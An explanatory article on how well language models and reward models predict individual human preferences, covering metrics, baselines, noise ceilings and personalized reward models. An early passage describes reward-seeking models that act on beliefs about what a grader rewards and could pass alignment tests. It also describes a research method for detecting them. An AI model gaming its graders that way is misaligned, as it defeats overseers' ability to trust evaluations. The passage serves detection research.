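# How accurately language models predict individual human judgments and preferences

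## What counts as predicting a person, and how good could a prediction be?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Much of that text records what people think, want and do, and the models can also predict, to some degree, how people will answer a question or which of two options they will choose. AI companies collect raters' choices between pairs of chatbot responses and use them to train reward models, which score a response by how much people would prefer it. Social scientists and market researchers put a description of a person (a persona) into a model's prompt and have the model answer a survey in that person's place. The result is called a simulated respondent, or a digital twin if the description comes from one real person's data. Psychologists train models further on trial-by-trial records of experiments. These separate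 lines of work all report accuracies, but the figures are less comparable than they look, because a model can score 75% whether or not it has any information about the person.

How well a model can predict people matters for AI safety because people judge AI systems largely by their behavior, and a system that predicts its judges well can show them what they want to see. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes models that act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. Such a model may score as well on alignment tests as one that shares its developers' aims. The two should behave differently when the reward-seeking model is wrong about the grader, because it will follow its mistaken belief. To test for reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's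 preferences, then measured how far each copy's behavior followed the claim. A model's errors about its overseers may therefore be evidence about its motives, but they don't prove bad ones, since a well-meaning model can also misjudge what people want.

### The average, the spread and the person

Suppose four people rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each statement is an item, the general word for any single question, comparison or trial. A model predicts all twelve answers perfectly, but then someone mixes up the files, so Omar gets Ruth's predictions, Lena gets Omar's, Piotr gets Lena's and Ruth gets Piotr's. Each cell in this table of invented data shows the person's answer, then the misfiled prediction.

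| | Ban cars downtown | I enjoy cooking | Strangers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 / 3 | 7 / 6 | 2 / 2 |
| Omar | 5 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 4 / 2 |
| Lena | 2 / 5 | 5 / 6 | 4 / 4 |
| Piotr | 3 / 2 | 6 / 5 | 2 / 4 |
| Item mean | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 |

Every column of predictions still holds the same four numbers as the column of answers, so the item mean (the average human answer to an item) and the spread of answers around it are both right. That is enough for a pollster who wants only the mean and spread. But the predictions now show Ruth, who would like cars out of the city center, as mildly against the idea, and Lena as more in favor of it than she is.

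Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, call these targets item-mean fidelity, distributional fidelity and individual fidelity, and they ran the same shuffle on real predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had predicted the answers of 1,728 study participants from records of their earlier survey responses. When the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions among participants in the same study, 10,000 times, the individual fidelity score fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The original predictions therefore contained some information about individuals, but not much.

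A prediction can also target the typical answer among people who share a profile, which lies between the average of everyone and the answer of one person, and is easy to mistake for the latter. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built each of 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The answers from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. The real participants' answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile, which is lower than the correlation for either model.

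The target that matters depends on the use. A system judged by a large pool of anonymous raters can do fairly well by predicting the average answer, but a system with a single overseer would need to predict that person's own answers.

### What each score rewards

Percent correct counts only exact matches, so the best guess is the answer the person is most likely to give. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer, so a near miss adds little to it. Some studies convert this error into an "accuracy" by dividing it by the distance between the scale's endpoints and subtracting the result from one. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a digital twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale where the human answered 5, and scores 0.833. These accuracies tend to be high. Always predicting the midpoint of that scale, for example, scores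 at least 0.5 whatever people answer. Any comparison with percent correct should therefore include a warning that the two measures differ.

The best prediction depends on the score. Suppose a person would answer 1 with a probability of 45%, 2 with 15% and 7 with 40%. The best guess for percent correct is 1, the most likely answer. The best guess for absolute error is the median, 2, and for squared error it is the mean, 3.55, which this person would never answer. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that forecasters therefore have reason to report different numbers depending on how they will be scored. A model can do poorly on one score only because its predictions are better suited to another.

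None of these scores measures whether the model can tell people apart. To measure this, researchers take one item at a time and correlate predictions with answers across people, which shows, as Kinzinger and Hartmann put it, who scores higher than whom. The correlation has to be computed within one item because a correlation across different questions can be high even when the model's predictions reflect only that people like cooking more than they trust strangers.

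Three imperfect predictors for the four people above show how far the scores can disagree:

| Prediction | Percent correct | Mean absolute error | Correlation across people, within each item | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled predictions | 17% | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| The item mean for everyone | 17% | 1.00 | none: predictions do not vary | none |
| Right person, always one point too low | 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

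A predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone can have the same absolute error as one that ranks everyone perfectly, and a higher percent correct. The one that ranks people perfectly does better on correlation, but correlation doesn't penalize predictions that are always too low by the same amount or that exaggerate every difference.

The last column holds the measure that Ahn and colleagues use for individual fidelity. Call the difference between one person's answer and the item mean that person's deviation, *d*. Subtract the same human item mean from the model's prediction to get a predicted deviation, *d̂*. Then pool every pair of person and item, and square the correlation between the two:

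de-meaned R² = corr(*d*, *d̂*)²

A score of 1 means that the predicted deviations have a perfect straight-line relationship with the real ones, and 0 means that they are no help in a straight-line prediction. A model gets no credit for knowing the item means, but if it runs too high on some items and too low on others, those offsets stay in *d̂* and lower the correlation. Subtracting the model's own item means instead of the human ones raises the score for the GPT-4.1 predictions from 4.44% to 5.70%. Because squaring discards the sign, a model that predicted everyone's deviations backwards would score well, so it is worth checking that the correlation is positive.

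Some models give a probability for each possible answer instead of naming one. They are usually scored by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better. If a person chooses A over B 90% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 averages 0.33 on this person. A model that gives A 0.99 averages 0.47, because it scores 4.6 whenever the person chooses B, and a model that gives each option 0.5 averages 0.69. The first two have the same percent correct, since both would guess A. Negative log-likelihood thus rewards well-calibrated confidence, which percent correct doesn't measure. But a model can score fairly well without knowing anything about individuals, by giving everyone the group's true proportions of A and B. The score for blind guessing also depends on the number of options (0.69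 for two and 1.61 for five), so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

### Chance, the average answer and the same person two weeks later

A prediction score is hard to interpret without reference points. The lowest is chance, the accuracy of random guessing. The average-answer baseline gives everyone the item's mean or most common answer. Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for the same 1,052 American adults, who answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of US attitudes), filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money.

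| Task and score | Random guessing | Average answer for everyone | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, percent correct | 35% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Economic games, mean absolute error (0–1 scale) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Big Five traits, mean absolute error (1–5 scale) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

On each task, predicting the average answer gets roughly halfway from random guessing to people's own consistency, which is a lot for a method that makes the same prediction for every person.

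Studies often report normalized accuracy (retest), which is a model's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement. A score of 1.0 means the model matches someone's answers as well as that person does two weeks later, but a score of 0 does not correspond to random guessing. On the General Social Survey figures, random guessing scores about 0.44, and choosing the most common answer to each question scores about 0.75. A model described as "75% as accurate as people themselves" could therefore have learned nothing about any of them.

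A fair criticism of the average-answer baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues exclude the target person's own answer from the average, but they still need everyone else's, which a model wouldn't have for a new question. This advantage may be modest where good public data exist. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 edition of the survey instead of from their own sample, the baseline still got 56.3% on the 132 items that allowed the comparison. Still, a model that loses to the baseline could be useful for questions nobody has asked yet. Losing also doesn't prove that the model's predictions capture nothing about individuals, as the one-point-too-low predictor shows. But high accuracy isn't evidence that they do if the average answer would have been just as accurate.

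### Why a model can beat people's agreement with themselves

People can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Classical test theory, the standard account in psychology, treats an observed answer as a true score plus an error that varies each time. If part of the answer is random, no predictor can be right every time, and the best score any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. For percent correct, this ceiling differs from test-retest agreement, though many readers treat the two as the same.

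Say a person answers A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, independently each time. They give A twice with probability 0.81 and B twice with probability 0.01, so they agree with themselves 82% of the time. A predictor that always says A is right 90% of the time. In general, for a person who favors A with probability *p* (at least one half):

- self-agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)²
- the best guess is right with probability *p*
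- the gap between them is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The best guess's accuracy is never below self-agreement, because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a fixed guess adds no noise. The two are equal for people who pick either option with equal probability and for people who never waver. The gap is widest at *p* = 0.75, where self-agreement is 62.5% and the best guess is right 75% of the time. The gap is also never negative with more than two options, because self-agreement is then the sum of the options' squared probabilities. That sum can't exceed the probability of the most likely option, which is the best guess's accuracy.

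The retest figure alone doesn't determine how far above it the ceiling lies. On two-option items, an agreement of 82% could come from a person who leans 90–10 on every item, which gives a ceiling of 90%. It could also come from someone who is certain on 64% of the items and picks at random on the other 36%, which gives a ceiling of 82%. Memory can make the retest overstate the ceiling, because a person who picks at random the first time, then remembers the choice and repeats it, will show perfect self-agreement on an answer that nobody could have predicted better than half the time. A real change of mind between the two sessions can make the retest understate the ceiling. The 79.5% for the General Social Survey is therefore a sensible reference point but not a strict limit, and a normalized accuracy (retest) above 1.0 could occur without any error.

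De-meaned R² behaves differently, because for this score reliability does set a cap. Write a deviation as a stable part plus noise, and suppose that the noise is unrelated to the prediction. The best conceivable prediction is the stable part itself, and its squared correlation with the observed deviation is

variance of the stable part ÷ (variance of the stable part + variance of the noise)

When people answer the same items twice, only the stable part of their answers is common to both. The correlation between the two sets of answers, each measured from its item mean, therefore equals the stable fraction of the variance. This retest correlation, unsquared, is the highest possible R². Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612 on a set of survey items that participants answered twice, so the highest possible de-meaned R² on those items is 61.2%.

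The cap on a model's plain correlation is the square root of the retest correlation of 0.612, or 0.78. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would therefore beat the retest correlation and still be below the cap. This is possible because a person's earlier answer has its own noise, as it does with percent correct. Used as a prediction, that earlier answer has an R² of only 0.612 squared, or about 37%.

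### Two raters instead of one

The same algebra applies to agreement between different people, which matters when many raters judge the same material. If three quarters of raters prefer response A to response B, two raters drawn at random agree 62.5% of the time, and a model that picks A agrees with a random rater 75% of the time. More generally, if one rater chooses A with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The better of the two fixed guesses, always A or always B, matches the two raters on average at least as often as they agree with each other. If one rater always chooses A and the other always chooses B, they never agree, but either guess is right half the time on average.

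Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two artificial annotators labeled examples at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and the researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of the noisy labels. On 100 new examples, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67 on the F1 score (a measure of agreement on positive labels), compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves. The researchers note that, because the two annotators followed identical rules, the result applies equally to one annotator who labels everything twice. When the annotators relied heavily on a second variable that the model could not see, however, the model scored lower than they did. Human agreement therefore does not limit what a model could achieve, although a particular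 model may fall short of it.

When several people judge the same items, researchers can estimate a tighter ceiling on prediction accuracy. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten participants saw the same pairs of sentences and chose one sentence from each. The researchers predicted each participant's choice from the majority vote of the other nine to get a lower bound on the noise ceiling, then included the participant's own vote to get an upper bound. No model that gives one answer per pair could beat that upper bound on those data, but a model with enough information about each participant could. If six people firmly prefer one sentence and four firmly prefer the other, the majority vote predicts 60% of their choices correctly, while someone who knew all ten people's preferences would predict every choice correctly.

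## How often does a reward model pick the response that human raters preferred?

Recent reward models are usually between 55% and 80% accurate at picking which of two chatbot responses people preferred, compared with 50% for random guessing. Unlike the personalized versions that some researchers train, a standard reward model gives a response the same score no matter who is judging it, so at best it can predict what most raters would choose.

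### Turning choices into scores

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then chooses the response they prefer. A reward model trained on these choices takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high numbers.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If responses A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

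probability that the rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the formula from a simple account of choice. Each response has a fixed value to the rater plus some noise that varies from one judgment to the next, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

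Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a partly trained reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 69%. The negative log-likelihood is 0.37 if the rater chooses A and 1.17 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the sum of these values over all recorded choices, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood of those choices.

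Each recorded choice changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the other option. The model gives A a 69% probability here, so a vote for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.69. If three quarters of raters choose A, the widening is larger on average (0.75 × 0.31 = 0.23, against 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.17). The gap grows until it reaches 1.10, where the formula gives A a 75% probability and the two effects balance.

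Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they give the higher score, by any margin, to the response the rater chose.

A single score also imposes a consistent ranking, and a group of raters may not have one. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of choices favor response A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. This happens if three equal groups of raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Picking the majority's choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time. Any ranking goes against the majority on at least one pair, so no set of scores can do better than 56%. A reward model that distinguishes responses more finely loses less information, but its scores also conflict with more of these cycles. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the researchers often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate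 level of detail.

### Correct responses and preferred responses

Several well-known benchmarks for reward models mostly test qualities such as correctness and safety rather than agreement with people's choices. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some of its pairs compare working code with buggy code, and others test whether a model should have refused a request. RM-Bench, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content and resist bias from style. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts written by people and includes factual questions, math and precise instructions. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that such benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for alignment rather than what different users prefer.

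*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people and a separate part on correctness. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). PPE's accuracy score excludes ties.

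*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both kinds of test. The first four rows below are reward models and the last is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
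| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 82.6% | 78.2% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 74.4% | 61.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 67.7% |

The smallest model here, with 0.6 billion parameters, is ten points behind the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM on RewardBench but slightly ahead of it on real votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a more extreme case, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which gets 76.7% on RewardBench 2 but only 52.3% on the PPE votes, barely better than chance.

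One reason is that the highest achievable accuracy differs between the two kinds of test. If one program works and the other crashes, careful raters should all choose the same one, so a perfect model could get close to 100%. A vote on two decent answers to an open question is harder to predict because it depends on who is voting and partly on chance. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar contrast when language models judged answers for accuracy. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were right on 95% to 98% of all items but on only 57% to 83% of the ambiguous ones.

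The tests also measure different skills. INF-ORM's accuracy falls from 92.1% on the easy part of RM-Bench to 54.0% on the hard part, where the wrong response has the more polished style. This is a fault in a model meant to judge correctness, but a model meant to predict people's choices has to take style into account because people respond to it. Training on checked judgments evidently improved benchmark scores more than training on people's unaided preferences. When Liu and colleagues showed annotators only the conversation and the two responses, training on their choices raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Training on the choices of annotators who had detailed guidance, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points.

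Frick and colleagues trained versions of a language model with different reward models and had Arena users vote on the resulting chatbots. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that did worse in the votes.

### Accuracy on recent votes

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on Arena votes that had a clear winner. Arena developed one in-house. It has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from the table above.

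| Type of prompt | Arena's in-house model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small. The math figures come from 120 pairs, so chance alone could easily move the 87.5% by six points in either direction. Across the 696 pairs in the last three rows, the in-house model scored 76% and the public one 63%. The in-house model had the advantage of being trained on a very large number of human preferences, probably including many from the same website. Li and colleagues describe the test preferences as held out, but the model may still have been trained on other votes by the same people.

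The public model did better on PPE (70.6%) than on most of these newer votes. The newer responses may be closer in quality, and many of the prompts come from an expert set. The PPE votes are public and may also have leaked into the training data, a risk that Frick and colleagues anticipated. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

Excluding ties makes all these accuracies higher than they would be across every comparison people judge. A voter who sees no difference between two responses has no preference to predict, but a reward model will still score one of them higher.

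Developers also ask general-purpose language models to choose between responses, without training a separate reward model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each matched between 67% and 68% of the PPE votes, which was better than the specialized reward models of their time did in Liu and colleagues' comparison. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models and found that the order of the two responses affected the verdicts. It also found that the models' preferences could differ systematically from people's even after correcting for order.

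A newer judge did much worse on a harder task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history. The same language model wrote both, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. On 291 pairs for which participants had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 picked the preferred response 58.1% of the time, although it could see the personal information. Always choosing the response written without personal information would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 overestimated how much participants liked personalization. It favored the personalized response in 67% of comparisons in a version of the test that combined both response orders, while participants favored it in 45%.

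The researchers then trained a small model on the participants' choices. One version used twelve features, such as the relative length of the responses and whether the personal information was relevant to the query. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by participants held out of training. More headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of a preference for the personalized response. Because the researchers selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference, the 58.1% figure is not a fair estimate of how well language models judge ordinary responses. The result does show that a capable model can have detailed information about a person and still misjudge what the person wants.

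### How often people agree with each other

Agreement between raters varies with the material and the rules for counting ties. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement for Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless responses. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators, one of them trained experts, judged the same 209 pairs and agreed on 70%, or 77% without ties. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 64% of the time and with the other group 44%, so its measured accuracy depends on whose choices serve as the standard.

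OpenAI's InstructGPT helped establish this way of training chatbots. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers who had contributed training data and about 70% of the choices of labelers who had not. Labelers in the first group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those in the second group about 77%. The small drop in the models' accuracy between groups suggests that they had mostly learned preferences that labelers shared.

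Accuracies between 70% and 80% are still common, but the task has changed. InstructGPT's labelers were contractors following instructions, while Arena voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions. Frick and colleagues also chose strong models that developers had already trained on human preferences, because they expected those responses to be harder to judge. The training sets have grown too: Liu and colleagues used 26 million pairs, most of them labeled by language models under human guidance. A reward model from 2026 may therefore be a much better predictor than one from 2022 with the same accuracy.

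The algebra for two raters turns an agreement rate into a range for the ceiling. Treat the raters as random draws from one large pool, and suppose that two of them agree on a share *s* of the pairs. The best possible predictor that makes one guess per pair is then right on a share between

*s* and (1 + √(2*s* − 1)) ÷ 2

If raters agree with each other 63% of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 75%. For InstructGPT, where agreement was 73%, it could be anywhere from 73% to 84%. The ceiling is at the low end if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the high end if they split in the same proportion on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have been anywhere from almost perfect at predicting the typical labeler to 12 points below the ceiling.

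Models usually score higher when compared with a majority vote than with individual raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged pairs of arguments. Two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. When people agree that rarely, even the best possible guess for each pair would match an individual's judgment at most about 67% of the time. If every pair split 67 to 33, a model that sided with the majority on 72% of pairs would agree with a random individual about 58% of the time, hardly more often than another person would.

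Averages over many people are also much more stable than individual choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means perfect consistency. A developer can therefore get a dependable measure of which kind of response people like on average, even when the raters' individual votes are hard to predict.

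### Noise, disagreement and model error

A reward model falls short of 100% accuracy because of rater noise, disagreement between raters and model error. Suppose half of all raters choose response A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. Someone who knew which group each rater belonged to would be right 80% of the time, so noise accounts for 20 points of the shortfall. A predictor that must make the same guess for every rater does best by always picking A, which is right 60% of the time, so disagreement accounts for another 20 points. If a reward model averages 55% on pairs like this one, the remaining 5 points are model error.

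Researchers could separate noise from disagreement by measuring, on the same pairs, how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with other raters. In the example, test-retest agreement is 70% and agreement between raters is 52%. The difference equals twice the variance, across raters, of the probability of choosing A. It would be zero if all raters had the same probability of choosing A, even if they often changed their choices. Researchers can't calculate either figure from Arena's votes, because each visitor normally votes once on a pair that nobody else sees.

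*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does report test-retest agreement. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their original choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. The researchers describe their trained model's 72.8% as approaching the 73.9%. But by the same formula as before, a retest figure of 73.9% is consistent with a noise ceiling anywhere from 74% to 85%.

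Noise would then account for 15 to 26 points of the trained model's 27-point shortfall, leaving 1 to 12 points for other causes. GPT-5.2 fell short by 42 points on the same kind of pairs, so at least 16 of those points need another explanation. These estimates are rough because the 73.9% comes from only 46 repeated judgments and could easily be off by 13 points. Counting a switch to "about the same" as a change of mind also exaggerates the noise, while participants who remembered their earlier choices would make it look smaller.

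It is harder to say how much of the rest is disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments per pair. Noise alone could produce much of that, since two raters who each choose A 80% of the time will differ 32% of the time. On harmlessness, however, raters agreed completely on 87% of examples, so the amount of conflict depends on what raters are asked to judge.

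Some disagreement between raters goes away when they discuss it. The annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), who ranked long research reports, agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing the cases they had ranked differently. They may have pointed out mistakes that others had missed, or some may have given in without being persuaded.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic problem that raters may have no settled preference. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such noise can therefore change which answer a reward model learns to treat as right, rather than simply averaging out. Consistent raters can also mean different things by the same word. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and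 another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may disagree about the instructions more than about the responses. Better instructions might fix that, but wouldn't reduce a real difference in values.

Model error is easier to establish, because if one model predicts the same pairs better than another, the worse one had room to improve. On the 696 pooled Arena pairs, the in-house model was right 12 to 13 points more often than the public model. Noise and disagreement affect both models equally, so about a third of the public model's 37-point shortfall must be model error, give or take sampling error. GPT-5.2 also had room to improve, since it was about 15 points behind a twelve-feature model on the personalization pairs. How much model error remains in the better model in each comparison is unknown, because nobody has measured the highest accuracy possible on those votes.

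## Can a reward model learn what one particular rater prefers?

A personalized reward model can score the same response differently for different people, so in principle it could predict each person's choice even when they disagree. So far, however, personalized models have predicted people's real choices at most a few percentage points more accurately than a good non-personalized model, and one careful test found no improvement.

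### Shared scores and personal weights

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more choices than most people will ever make. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore share most of the model between people. A frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Training then finds a few reward directions, each of which turns the embedding into a score. Nobody decides in advance what the directions measure, but one might end up tracking detail and another warmth. Each person has a weight for each direction, and the reward of response A for user *u* is

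*r*ᵤ(A) = *w*ᵤ₁ *r*₁(A) + *w*ᵤ₂ *r*₂(A) + … + *w*ᵤₖ *r*ₖ(A)

The scores *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the same for every rater, and only the weights differ. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The difference between two responses' rewards then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 for detail and 0 for warmth, while response B scores 0.5 and 1.0. If a rater's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, the rewards are 1.6 and 0.6, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 73%. If the weights are reversed, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability falls to 38%.

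Training fits the directions and the weights together, using the choices of many people. For a new person, the directions stay fixed and only the weights are fitted. With two directions, that means finding a single number, so a handful of choices might be enough. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* uses a similar weighted sum and infers a person's weights from about ten responses.

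The other common approach puts information about the person in the prompt. In *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates possible reasons for someone's earlier choices and keeps those that help predict the person's other choices. It then writes a short profile from those reasons, which is added to the prompt of the model that judges new responses, often with a few of the person's past choices as examples.

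### LoRe's published gains

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses. For people held out of the main training, LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy with fewer than four examples from each, compared with 61.0% for a non-personalized model trained on the same data. If it holds up, that is a large gain from so few examples.

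Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify them by that punctuation. When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model that supplied the embeddings. Bose and colleagues told them privately that the bug had affected the published figures. The size of the effect is unclear, because the faulty code's 98% is also far from the published 71%.

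Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reran LoRe on PRISM, where it scored 63.0%, compared with 64.4% for a non-personalized model. They also repeated a test on Reddit TLDR, in which 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. LoRe's advantage there fell from the published 5.6 points to 0.5, because the non-personalized model rose from 60.0% to 67.8% while LoRe rose only from 65.6% to 68.3%.

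The same happened to another method, *PAL* (Chen et al., 2025), which represents each person as a mixture of typical raters. In its published results on the Reddit summaries, PAL beat the previous best method by 1.7% for people in the training data and by 36% for new people. When Cai and colleagues ran it, it scored about 66% for both groups, two points below the non-personalized model. A large gain from personalization may therefore be due more to a weak baseline than to the method.

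### Splitting the gain into shared and personal parts

Training on a new dataset teaches a model what most raters in that dataset like, so a personalized model can beat the base reward model without learning anything personal. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, separates the two effects by splitting each person's weights into a population term and a personal term:

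*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + *δ*ᵤ

All users share *w̄*, and *δ*ᵤ is how far user *u* departs from it. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero leaves an ordinary reward model that treats everyone alike, and the resulting change in accuracy is what the personal terms contributed. Unlike LoRe's weights, the personal terms can be negative, so the model can represent someone who dislikes exactly what others like.

The researchers used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues created Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) because they thought that the responses in datasets such as PRISM were too alike to reveal differences in values. For example, a person who would prefer a religious answer to a question about grief can't show it if every answer on offer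 is secular. When they drew four responses to an everyday request from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, 60% did. They used this second method to collect Community Alignment.

The main test used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and held out new conversation turns from the same people. The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices correctly. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 points, while the corrected version of LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the base model. LoRe had mostly memorized its training data, correctly predicting 99.5% of the choices it had seen but 61% of new ones.

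The 3.0-point gain came entirely from the shared term. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the training penalty on large personal terms, which might have suppressed them, made no difference, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

The researchers also fitted the shared term on 140 people and then tried to adapt it to 60 new ones:

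| Choices used from each new person | Base reward model | Shared term only | Shared and personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The shared term improved predictions for people outside the training data about as much as for people in it. Adapting it to the individual never helped, and with few examples it probably hurt because the personal term was fitting noise. Results on PRISM were similar. In a single fit, the shared term raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a direction fitted to one person's choices predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else's.

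### Would the method have found personal preferences?

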